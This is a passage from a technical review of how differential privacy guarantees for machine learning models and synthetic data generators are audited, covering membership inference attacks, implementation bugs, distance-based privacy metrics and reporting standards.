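The choice of threshold can also inflate the result. Many auditors have tried every threshold on the same set of scores and reported the highest ε, which is partly due to chance. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated 10,000 such audits in each of several settings where they knew the true μ. The audits' lower limits should have exceeded the true μ at most 5% of the time, but in one setting they did so 19.4% of the time.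 An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on separate runs or by requiring a higher confidence level at each threshold. When Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed five earlier audits with valid methods, the audited ε fell by between 5% and 93%. Part of that drop occurs because the valid methods set the lower limit lower than necessary.

### Auditing from a single training run

Few developers can train a large model 1,000 times. In 2023, Steinke and colleagues introduced an auditing method that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the attacker scores every canary, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

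If δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the same limit as for randomised response. The auditor finds the smallest ε that makes the number of correct guesses plausible. If 80 of 100 guesses are correct, ε is at least 0.96 with 95% confidence, and if all 100 are correct, it is at least 3.5. The scores are correlated because they come from one model, but the calculation remains valid because the coin flips are independent. The auditor has to fix the number of guesses in advance to avoid reintroducing the selection problem.

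The original method loses a lot of information. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated it with 5,000 canaries on an image classifier with a proved ε of 8, and got an audited ε of about 3.1 after correcting for selection. A later version by Mahloujifar and colleagues, which uses the Gaussian trade-off curve, gave about 4.4 under the same protocol. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reports single-run results at 63% to 84% of the theoretical limit. These results were close enough to the limit to expose programming errors that earlier single-run audits had missed, such as noise scaled for half the actual clipping length.

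These methods were designed for models trained with DP-SGD. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) applies the idea to synthetic data. It treats the released dataset as the output of one run and aims for tests that work with any generator.

### Loose accounting

If the accounting were very loose, even an attacker with all the access the proof allows would fall well short of the proved ε. Nasr and colleagues tested this in 2023 with an attacker that observed every noisy update and could replace the canary's gradient with one that was easy to detect. Dorseuil and colleagues reran this audit on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured an ε of 14.1 when the proved ε was 16, and 6.8 when it was 8. Valid threshold selection lowered these figures to 12.0 and 5.4.

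Many audits of models with ε = 10 produce estimates of ε near zero. Loose accounting can't explain this gap, at least when the developer used a modern accountant. Some of the gap is due to the limited number of runs and the cautious statistics.

### Less access for the attacker

Two audits tested how much hiding the intermediate steps of training protects privacy. Cebere and colleagues showed the attacker only the initial and final models but let the attacker insert gradients during training. The corrected audited ε was 6.6, compared with a proved ε of 8. In a 2024 audit, Annamalai and De Cristofaro showed the attacker only the final model but let the attacker choose unfavourable starting weights. The corrected audited ε was 8.1, compared with a proved ε of 10.

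Hiding the intermediate models therefore doesn't guarantee much protection in the worst case. Both results come from small problems (a housing dataset and the fine-tuning of a network's last layer). Both attackers also influenced the training, and with ordinary training the final model may leak much less.

An attacker who has only synthetic data is at a greater disadvantage. In *What do you want from theory alone?*, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024) audited two implementations each of several private generators for tabular data. These included PrivBayes and MST, which are marginal-based, and DPWGAN, a privately trained GAN. Each experiment trained 10,000 models, with 6,000 used to train the attack, 2,000 to choose its threshold and 2,000 to measure its errors. The table shows the audited ε for a claimed ε of 4, measured on tiny datasets they designed to maximise leakage.

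| Generator (implementation) | Attacker has synthetic data | Attacker has the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (DataSynthesizer) | 4.35 | 4.62 |
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | 2.64 | 3.35 |
| MST (competition version) | about 0 | 2.06 |
| MST (Smartnoise) | about 0 | 3.22 |
| DPWGAN (competition version) | about 0 | 2.88, with control over gradients |

MST showed no measurable leakage when the attacker had only synthetic data, but leakage not far below the guarantee when the attacker had access to the model. The two attacks were also different, because an attack on model parameters can't run on synthetic records. The synthetic data may contain little evidence of membership, for which the analysis of black-box access in *Neurocomputing* offers a possible explanation, or the attack may have missed that evidence.

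### Ordinary records instead of worst-case ones

The guarantee covers the most exposed record anyone could add to any dataset. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) varied the canary but kept the proved ε at 10 and based the attack on the final model's loss. They trained 200 classifiers with each canary and 200 without it.

| Canary | Audited ε, CIFAR-10 | Audited ε, MNIST |
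|---|---|---|
| Real image with a wrong label | 0.47 | 2.45 |
| Image altered to mislead the classifier | 1.14 | 3.03 |
| Artificial image along the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 | 3.46 |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of canary changed the measured leakage about sixfold. These figures are estimates rather than certified lower bounds, because Modi and colleagues chose the threshold using the same scores and assumed a Gaussian curve. Both shortcuts applied to every canary, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

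Measured leakage also depends on the records other than the target. An attack on synthetic data from Hazy's PrivBayes at ε = 4 gave an audited ε of 1.38 when the attacker had to detect whether the target record was present, and 2.64 when the attacker had to distinguish one copy of the record from two. The datasets that leaked most also differed between implementations of the same generator, so an auditor can't reuse one worst-case dataset everywhere.

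### A weak attack

To isolate the effect of attack strength, Annamalai and colleagues ran two attacks with the same access against the same generators. One measured the distance from the target record to the closest synthetic record, a check that many commercial and open-source tools use. The other counted how many synthetic records matched various combinations of the target's values and trained a classifier on these counts using shadow models.

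The count-based attack detected leakage above the claimed ε in 16 of 24 experiments on census and fire-service data. The distance attack detected it in only 7 of those 16. In the other 9, its AUC was close to 0.5, while the count-based attack's was at least 0.95. The distance attack works only if the generator produces something close to the whole record, but a generator can reveal membership through small changes in many counts without copying anyone's record.

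### Errors in private generators

The 16 violations came from four implementations, which all wrongly read the list of possible values for each column directly from the private data. If only one person in a dataset has a certain occupation, that occupation can appear in the synthetic data only when the person's record is present, and the noise added later doesn't hide this.

Annamalai and colleagues then used datasets in which adding the target didn't change the list of values, which allowed them to look for other errors:

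- Synthcity's DPWGAN reused a random seed. Its output was therefore the same in every run on the same data, which left no randomness to protect anyone.
- DataSynthesizer's PrivBayes had an audited ε of 4.62 for a claimed ε of 4. Annamalai and colleagues suspect its preprocessing of the data.
- An older version of the same program added too little noise. For claims of ε = 1 and 2, the audited values were 2.03 and 3.92, close to the true values, which were twice the claims. At a claimed ε of 10 the audit missed the error, because 2,000 test models can't certify so large a value for this kind of noise.
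- The competition version of DPWGAN leaked when the batch size was 1 and ε was small. At a claimed ε of 0.1, the audited ε was 35.8.

Experts who reviewed the code for a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had missed the last error. For small ε, the program used the exact size of the private dataset to decide when to stop training, so adding one record changed the number of training steps, and this change was detectable in the synthetic data. The audited ε was 35.8, close to the maximum the Gaussian formula can give with 2,000 test models, so the attack was almost always right. The exact figure means little because this leak doesn't follow a Gaussian curve.

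The attacks with access to the model did not expose this violation, although they had more information. They examined only the discriminator, while the error mainly affected the generator.

### Audits of PATE-GAN

In a companion study, *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) audited six public PATE-GAN implementations, three of them written by developers of the original method. Each had a claimed guarantee of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The attacker had only synthetic data, and with 400 test outputs of each kind, the audit could not measure an ε above about 4.7.

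All six implementations leaked more than their claimed privacy guarantees allowed. They did so both on a hand-made dataset of four identical records plus an unusual one, and on real medical records of 858 patients with a target drawn from the data. The researchers then read the code and found 19 privacy violations.

| Error | Implementations affected |
|---|---|
| Teachers don't train on separate parts of the data | 4 |
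| Column ranges or other metadata come straight from the private data | 4 |
| Error in the privacy accountant | 3 |
| Wrong type or amount of noise | 3 |
| No teachers at all, only one discriminator that sees all the data | 2 |
| Wrong scale for δ | 2 |
| Exact share of each class passed to the generator | 1 |

Some of the mistakes were tiny. For example, one program used Python's exclusive-or operator (`^`) where it needed the power operator (`**`). Ganev and colleagues reported the errors in June 2024, and the developers had fixed none of them by February 2025.

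The result for the Smartnoise implementation suggests that PATE-GAN's proof may be wrong. The implementation's only listed violation was an accountant that greatly overstated ε, which should have made the program too cautious, yet the audit still found too much leakage. The proof is based on an earlier analysis of PATE, but it handles the noise scale inconsistently with that analysis and omits a condition that the earlier theorem requires.

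These errors could also help explain the implausible results for PATE-GAN in the *Synth-MIA* benchmark, if it used one of these implementations.

### Results above and below the claim

An audited ε above the claimed one is evidence that the guarantee is false. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) applies this rule to both ε and δ. The guarantee covers every attack, dataset and record, so a single counterexample refutes it. The mistake may be in the proof or in the program.

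Before drawing that conclusion, the auditor has to rule out chance and errors in the audit itself. A valid audit at 95% confidence can wrongly flag a correct program up to one time in 20, and choosing the threshold without correcting for that selection can raise this to almost one in five. The attack also has to detect only the record, and it is uncertain whether it did so in the NetShare result on network traffic.

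An audited ε below the claimed one doesn't establish safety, because the audit may have used a dataset that doesn't expose the flaw. For Smartnoise's MST at a claimed ε of 4, the attack on the synthetic data gave an audited ε of about 0 for one specially designed dataset. On ordinary census data, the same kind of attack on the same program identified membership almost perfectly because of the metadata error.

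### A null result from a health study

Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025), in *Aim High, Stay Private*, used an attack to support a real release of synthetic data. The original study followed about 600 first-year students at the University of Vermont with weekly surveys and Oura rings, which record sleep and heart rate. The researchers first showed that removing names wasn't enough to protect privacy. They linked four rows of ring data to rows of the survey by matching week, stress score and approximate hours of sleep.

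They then produced private synthetic versions with AIM, a generator that chooses which noisy marginals to measure. They attacked eight records, the four linked rows in each dataset, at ε = 10. The attacker knew the target's values and half of the real data, and guessed "member" if the closest synthetic record was near enough. The attack did about as well as random guessing for six records, slightly better for one, and worse for another. Ghasemizade and colleagues concluded that ε = 10 offers effective protection in practice and that ε = 5 is a fairly conservative choice.

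In the experiment, this attack couldn't reliably detect these eight records in data from this generator. That is useful evidence against crude failures, such as synthetic rows that copy a student's answers.

This audit can't support the broader conclusion. It used a type of attack that did no better than guessing in nine experiments where another attack was almost always right. The eight records were easy to link between two datasets, but they may not be the ones that most influenced the generator. Even if they had been a random sample and the attack had failed on all eight, up to 31% of the other records could still have been vulnerable to it, at 95% confidence. The data also contain several weekly rows per student, so a guarantee that covers one row gives weaker protection to the student as a whole.

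Lowering ε from 10 to 5 strengthens the formal guarantee, but the failed attack at ε = 10 gives no information about whether either level provides enough privacy.

### Protection against unknown attacks

The main argument for reporting ε is that the guarantee covers attacks no one has invented yet, while a measurement covers only the attacks someone ran. The guarantee extends to new attacks because, as Gomez and colleagues note, it doesn't depend on what the attacker knows or can compute.

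HAMP, a defence with no privacy proof, illustrates the difference. It trains a classifier to be less confident, then replaces the classifier's confidence scores with scores from random images, arranged to keep the original order. This defeats attacks that rely on confidence. Other researchers then designed an attack that uses only the predicted labels for 18 shifted or flipped versions of each image. When Modi and colleagues reproduced this attack, it identified 28.5% of mislabelled training images as training data, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

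Modi and colleagues propose a defence that repeatedly discards the records with the largest gradients during DP-SGD training. They prove that this leaves the guarantee unchanged at ε = 10, and for the artificial canary on CIFAR-10 the audited ε fell from 2.93 to 0. The defence may protect unusual records by removing them before the model memorises them, or it may remove the kind of canary that current audits depend on while leaving other records exposed. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities and say that their audited ε is no guarantee against all attacks. A better attack would raise the audited value, but the proved limit of 10 would still hold.

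This argument is strongest when ε is small, since the guarantee rules out little at ε = 10. It also depends on the proof and the program being correct, and audits are most useful for checking this.

### Comparing architectures

Suppose two generators both have a proved ε of 10, and audits give lower limits of 0.5 for the first and 3 for the second. The first generator's true ε could be anywhere from 0.5 to 10, and the second's anywhere from 3 to 10, so the first could still be less private. If both guarantees are correct, no audit can settle which generator is less private, because audits only provide lower limits, and these can't exceed 10. Proving that one generator has a smaller true ε would require a tighter proof for that generator.

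A difference in measured leakage between two models can still indicate how they compare under the attacks people are likely to use, provided the attacks on both are about equally good, which is hard to establish. For the same generator at the same ε, changing the attack and the attacker's access moved the audited ε from about 0 to more than 3. Even a reliable audited ε may not predict other kinds of leakage, since it barely correlated with memorisation in the language-model experiments by Hu and colleagues.

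In the comparison on handwritten digits, Sebag and colleagues attacked private GANs through the discriminator's output and measured near-zero leakage. That result may partly reflect a weak attack. When DPWGAN was audited with an attack of the same type, the measured ε was far below the claimed value of 4, but an attack with control over gradients raised it to 2.88.

A stronger comparison would insert the same canaries into the training data of both architectures, give the attacker equal access, and try several attacks on each. If the gap persisted as the attacks on the apparently safer model improved, it would be more likely to come from the models than from the attacks.

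## Which measures to report beside epsilon

A developer can report ε and δ alongside a tighter proven limit on privacy leakage, which a privacy accountant computes from the training settings, and a measurement, such as an attack's success against the finished model. The measurement covers only the attacks that someone ran, but it also reflects the architecture, the data and the code, which the privacy accounting leaves out.

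### What each measure can establish

| Measure | Proved limit or observation | Whose risk it describes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε and δ, μ, or the privacy profile | Proved upper limit | The most exposed record possible | Seconds |
| Greatest possible advantage, or greatest true positive rate at a chosen false positive rate | Proved upper limit | The most exposed record possible | Seconds |
| Measured advantage or AUC | Observation | The average tested record | From under a second to thousands of training runs |
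| Measured true positive rate at a low false positive rate | Observation | The tested records that are easiest to detect | The same, plus thousands of non-members |
| Attack success on one record over many training runs | Observation | That record | Hundreds or thousands of training runs per record |
| Audited ε | Statistical lower limit | The canaries and dataset the auditor chose | From one to thousands of training runs |
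| Uniform stability β | Proved upper limit, if its assumptions hold | The most exposed record possible | Little, but its constants are hard to measure |
| Generalisation gap | Observation | The average record | One trained model |
| Distance from synthetic to real records | Observation | No particular person | Seconds to minutes |

Attack advantage appears twice because it can be reported as a proved maximum or a measured value. A proved maximum of 0.11 holds against every attack if the code matches the proof, but a measured advantage of 0.11 could rise to 0.5 if someone invents a better attack. Developers who report an advantage therefore need to say which kind it is.

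The computation needed for a measurement depends mostly on how many generators the attacker has to train. In the *Synth-MIA* benchmark of tabular generators, where no attack needed shadow models, Ward and colleagues ran a simple distance attack in 0.14 seconds on average and their local likelihood attack in 27 seconds. Attacks that use shadow models need far more computation. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 shadow models and another 1,000 models for evaluation to measure the risk to a single record. Such attacks also need a lot of data. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) cites an evaluation that trained generators on 1,000 records each but needed 75,000 records in total.

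The best low-compute attack varies by dataset. In the benchmark, the local likelihood attack had the highest AUC most often, but on only 25.4% of the synthetic datasets, and every attack was the best on at least some of them. A developer should therefore run several attacks and take the final figure from records not used to choose the best one.

### Two attacks with the same advantage

Suppose two attacks both have an advantage of 0.05. The first identifies 5% of the members, never flags a non-member, and reveals nothing about anyone else. The second does slightly better than chance on everyone. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.125 for members and 0 for non-members.

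| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| AUC | 0.525 | 0.535 |
| True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.15% |

In the first attack, a member has a 5% chance of outranking every non-member and otherwise ties with them. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.05 + 0.95/2 = 0.525. The second attack has an AUC of Φ(0.125/√2), or about 0.535, so it looks slightly more dangerous by this measure.

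Comparing the attacks by true positive rate at a low false positive rate, here 0.1%, reverses that order. The first attack finds 5% of the members with no false positives, and flagging 0.1% of the remaining people at random brings the total to 5.1%. The second attack has to set its threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the non-members' average score, and only 0.15% of members score that high. The first attack therefore finds more than 30 times as many members.

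Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk In Context*, found a similar pattern in real generators. They compared conventional tabular generators, including a GAN and a diffusion model, with large pretrained models that produce new rows from examples in a prompt. None of them used differential privacy. The highest average AUC differed little, at 0.627 among the conventional neural generators and 0.667 among the pretrained models, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the highest true positive rates were 6.1% and 18.1% respectively.

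Kaissis and colleagues object that the choice of a "low" false positive rate is arbitrary, so researchers could pick whichever rate makes their result look best. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the rates before running the attack or by publishing the whole ROC curve.

Measuring a low false positive rate also requires many non-members. If an attack flags none of 200 non-members, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 non-members with no false positives.

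A single trained model can't show whether an attack always exposes the same people. Finding out requires retraining the model repeatedly on different selections of records. If the attack identifies a different 5% of members each time, everyone faces a 5% risk. If it always identifies the same people, they have no protection from it and the others face no risk from it.

### Precision when members are rare

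Precision is the share of flagged people who really are members. It depends on how common members are among the people the attacker considers, which is called the base rate. With a base rate of π,

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Most experiments test equal numbers of members and non-members, so π is one half. A real attacker might instead have a list of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the training data. The table applies this 1% base rate to the two invented attacks and to the attack by Sebag and colleagues on a private diffusion model at ε = 10. The second invented attack uses the threshold that maximizes its advantage.

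| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision at a 1% base rate | Precision if half are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 50 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Second attack | 525 | 47,025 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| Private diffusion model | 560 | 39,600 | 1.4% | 58% |

At this threshold, an attacker with such a list would learn almost nothing about any one person from the attack on the diffusion model. Someone the attack flagged would have a 1.4% chance of being a member, compared with 1% before the attack. Accuracy is even less useful at low base rates, since an attacker who always answers "non-member" would be right 99% of the time on such a list.

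Precision also has a proven upper limit. Kulynych and Honkela tabulate it for Gaussian trade-off curves, but their formula assumes that half the candidates are members. Under that assumption, an attack that finds 1% of the members can reach at most 96% precision when μ = 1. If only 1% of the candidates are members, the limit is about 19%. When μ = 2, which corresponds to ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the same change in base rate lowers the limit only from 99.9% to about 93%. A low base rate therefore guarantees little protection when ε is this large.

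The base rate is the share of people on the attacker's list whose records were in the training data, so it depends on the list rather than the model. An attacker who knows which hospital supplied the data can raise the base rate by removing everyone who was never a patient there. Developers should state the base rate they assume and ideally report precision at more than one.

### Distance-based measures

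Many companies and researchers check synthetic data by measuring its distance from real records, most commonly with the distance to the closest record (DCR). The developer measures the distance from each synthetic record to its nearest training record, does the same for real records held out of training, and compares the two sets of distances at a low percentile, often the 5th. The dataset passes if the synthetic records are at least as far from the training data as the held-out records are.

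A percentile can hide one person's exposure. If a generator copied one patient's record exactly into a synthetic dataset of 10,000 records, the 5th percentile would barely change.

Yao and colleagues tested how much leakage the DCR test misses. They paired each of three older generators with each of three tables of census and bank data, and attacked the 100 most unusual records in each of the nine combinations. In seven combinations, every synthetic dataset passed both the DCR test and a stricter test that added two similar measures. In the other two, at most 12% of the datasets failed the stricter test. Yet the attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 for many records in most combinations, and above 0.8 for some.

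Ordinary records were also at risk. Yao and colleagues attacked every training record of one generator on the Adult census data, and the AUC was at least 0.6 for 20% of them. They also attacked two diffusion models for tables whose synthetic data passed the DCR test, but the attacks still identified more than 10% of members without flagging any of 200 non-members. Random guessing would identify about 0.5% under the same condition.

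The average distance was no better as a continuous score. If greater distance protected people, it should correlate negatively with attack success. Across the two diffusion models and two attacks, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to 0.47. Each figure comes from only ten trained models, so none differs reliably from zero.

These experiments show that passing a distance test is not evidence of low membership risk, although they don't show how much differentially private generators leak, because none of the generators tested was differentially private. In the audits by Annamalai and colleagues, a distance attack likewise missed severe leakage that another attack detected.

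### Tests against known leakage

To find out whether a privacy measure works, researchers can put a known amount of leakage into a dataset and see whether the measure responds. Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, did this in three ways:

- They mixed real training records into a set of other real records, raising the share of the training data they leaked from none to all of it.
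- They overfitted generators until the validation loss was up to twice its lowest value.
- They trained differentially private generators with ε from 1 to 100.

In the first test, most measures rose in proportion to the share leaked, and the distance score rose from about 0 to 1. For one generator on the Adult data, overfitting also raised the distance score, from almost 0 to 0.53. Computing the distances took 7 to 135 seconds, while one attack that infers a missing attribute took up to an hour and a half. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues concluded that developers might prefer distance measures because they are stable and fast.

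This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but Yao's group looked for subtler traces than copied records and severe overfitting. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues also left out attacks based on shadow models, so they could compare distance measures only with weaker attacks. A distance test is therefore a reasonable check for copying, and failing it is a good reason not to release the data.

Membership attacks can also miss leakage that was inserted on purpose. DOMIAS, for example, compares how densely synthetic records and reference records cluster around a target record. On hospital data from Texas, it scored only 0.03 out of 1 even when the released dataset contained every training record. The researchers suggest that it fails when members and non-members lie in equally dense regions. Before trusting a low score, it is useful to check that the attack can detect deliberate leakage.

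The test with private generators was uninformative. Hardly any measure changed as ε rose from 1 to 100, but neither generator had learned the data properly, so there may have been little leakage to detect.

Plasencia Palacios and colleagues also describe a consensus study by Pilgram and colleagues (2025). Its panelists were long-serving editorial board members from a privacy journal and a privacy conference. They favoured simulated attacks because these model a concrete harm, such as revealing someone's identity or an unknown attribute.

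Scassola and colleagues propose a cheaper attack that needs only two training runs:

1. Split part of the data into two groups of equal size, and keep the rest as a shared group.
2. Train one generator on the first group plus the shared records, and another on the second group plus the shared records.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two synthetic datasets apart, continuing until it overfits.
4. Ask the classifier which group each real record came from, and report its AUC.

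If the generators have learned only general patterns, the classifier can do no better than guess. The method needs at most twice as many records as one training set contains. Scassola and colleagues report that it is about as sensitive as leading membership attacks. They and several of the researchers who tested the distance measures work for Aindo, which sells synthetic data, so independent replication would be valuable. The score also averages over all tested records, so it can hide a few badly exposed people.

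### Setting the noise by attack risk

Developers usually choose a target ε, set the noise to reach it, and then translate ε into a limit on attack risk. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to set the noise without first choosing ε. The developer chooses the highest acceptable attack risk, and a program searches for the least noise that keeps the trade-off curve within that limit. For DP-SGD with 10,000 steps, the search takes about a minute.

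Using the whole privacy curve instead of one (ε, δ) pair lets a developer add less noise for the same limit on attack advantage. Suppose a developer wants to add Gaussian noise to a computed result and limit the advantage to 0.10. Calculating from the pair alone, the developer needs ε = 0.20 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to μ ≈ 0.06. Calculating from the full Gaussian curve, μ = 0.25 is enough. Since the noise is inversely proportional to μ, the second calculation requires about a quarter as much noise. For DP-SGD, Kulynych and colleagues reduced the noise by a factor of up to 3.5.

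Adding less noise still weakens protection by other measures. In the example, ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ rises from 0.20 to 0.93, and the highest possible true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% rises from 0.12% to 0.23%. The developer loses this protection, although the original target of 0.10 did not require it.

Advantage can be a dangerous target on its own, because even a limit of 0.05 allows an algorithm to publish each record in full with probability 0.05. An advantage target of 0.5 allows a true positive rate of up to 60% at a false positive rate of 10%. Reaching the same target through ε, with a tiny δ, would lower that limit to 30%. Kulynych and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a maximum true positive rate at a low false positive rate. This reduces noise less than targeting advantage does, but it directly limits confident identification. They also advise developers to keep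 δ very small for algorithms that, unlike DP-SGD, can fail completely.

In experiments, this approach raised the accuracy of a private text classifier based on GPT-2 by 18.3 percentage points at the same proved limit on attacks. The improvement is relative to a limit derived from a single (ε, δ) pair, and the more accurate model may still leak more than the less accurate one.

Membership may not be the risk that matters most. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, derived one limit for attacks that single out a person, infer an attribute or reconstruct a record:

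success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

Here f is the trade-off function and the baseline is the attacker's chance of success without the model. With μ = 1, an attacker's chance of guessing a four-digit PIN can rise from 0.01% to at most 0.33%. For a yes-or-no attribute with even odds, the chance can rise from 50% to at most 84%. Using the formula required about 20% less noise than earlier ways of limiting these risks, and this reduction raised a text classifier's accuracy from 52% to 70%.

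The baseline has to suit the harm being measured. For state-level data from the 2020 US Census, the formula allows an attacker's success rate to rise by 52 percentage points in the worst case. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the paper gives an increase of less than 0.001 points. But someone who always guesses "healthy" is already right 99.99% of the time, so accuracy could rise by at most 0.01 points even if the data revealed every patient. The increase in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the risk to people who have the disease, and the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is more informative.

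Developers do not yet have a standard for acceptable attack risk. The method also can't account for differences between architectures, because they don't affect the trade-off curve.

### Official guidance

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, published in March 2025) arrange the things an evaluator should check into a pyramid, with ε and the privacy unit at the top. The protection these provide depends on the layers below, which include the correctness of the algorithm, the security of the system and how the organisation collects data. An evaluator who follows the guidelines therefore can't accept ε alone as proof of privacy.

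European law starts from identification. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are anonymous only if no one can identify a person by any means "reasonably likely to be used". Assessors have to consider the cost and time that identification would take, the technology available now, and how it is developing. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's panel of national data-protection authorities, named three risks that anonymisation must prevent:

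- singling out a person's record in the dataset
- linking two records about the same person or group
- inferring an attribute from other attributes with significant probability

None of these is the same as ε or membership inference, although Plasencia Palacios and colleagues use membership attacks to test for singling out. They also argue that attacks with many shadow models may require more resources than would count as reasonable means under the law. That argument is weaker for small tables, where training a generator takes little computation, and it will weaken further as computing costs fall.

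Some inferences succeed because of general patterns rather than leakage. An assessor can correct for this by running the same attack on people outside the training data and subtracting that success rate from the rate for people in the training data.

According to Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, NIST and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have both assessed synthetic data with statistical measures such as exact matches or distances. These measures can detect copying but can miss the leakage that Yao and colleagues found.

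### A template for comparing two architectures

The experts who took part in *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of how to label differentially private systems, wanted labels to include the privacy unit, the algorithm and its settings, utility, and empirical privacy measurements, as well as ε and δ. A comparison of two architectures needs all of these, along with controls that make the measurements comparable.

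| Item | What to report for each architecture |
|---|---|
| Data | The same pool of records and the same number of training records |
| Guarantee | Privacy unit, neighbouring convention, ε, δ and μ, or the full privacy profile if μ fits badly |
| Training | Sampling rate, steps, noise multiplier, and whether the code samples records as the proof assumes |
| Utility | One measure computed from generated data, at several privacy levels |
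| Attacker's access | The same for both, such as synthetic data only or the released generator |
| Attacks | Every attack that works on both, plus the strongest known attack on each |
| Control | The same attacks on a version trained without differential privacy |
| Training runs | At least 20 models per setting, with the average and range of every result |
| Average leakage | Advantage and AUC |
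| Confident identification | True positive rates at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, with at least 3,000 non-members, and precision at a stated base rate |
| Most exposed records | The same results for the 1% of records that are easiest to detect, and for inserted canaries |
| Check of the guarantee | Audited ε, its confidence level, and the highest value the audit could have found |

Generators need to be compared on training sets of the same size because smaller sets leak more. When Byun and colleagues increased the number of training rows from 32 to 128, the average AUC of the best attack on one generator fell from 0.668 to 0.587. That drop is larger than many reported differences between architectures.

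Researchers should compare leakage between models of equal utility, because better generators tend to leak more, as Ward and colleagues found across nine generators. Two models with the same ε rarely have the same utility, so researchers can train each architecture at several privacy levels, plot leakage against utility, and compare the curves where they overlap. They should also compare the models at equal ε, to find differences in leakage that ε doesn't predict. In that comparison, the sampling rate, number of steps and noise multiplier should match too, so that both runs have the same privacy trade-off curve.

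Each training run should use a different random half of the records, so that over 20 runs each record is in the training data for about half of the models. When researchers attack one model, the other 19 can serve as shadow models. To find the most exposed records without selecting those the attack identified by chance, researchers can rank the records using ten of the runs and measure the attack's success on the other ten.

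The control shows whether a low result is informative and gives a rough idea of whether the attacks on the two architectures are equally strong.

Developers who plan to publish the results of these tests should run them on public data or use artificial canaries. Attack results and distance scores for real training records come from the private data without added noise, so the differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover them.
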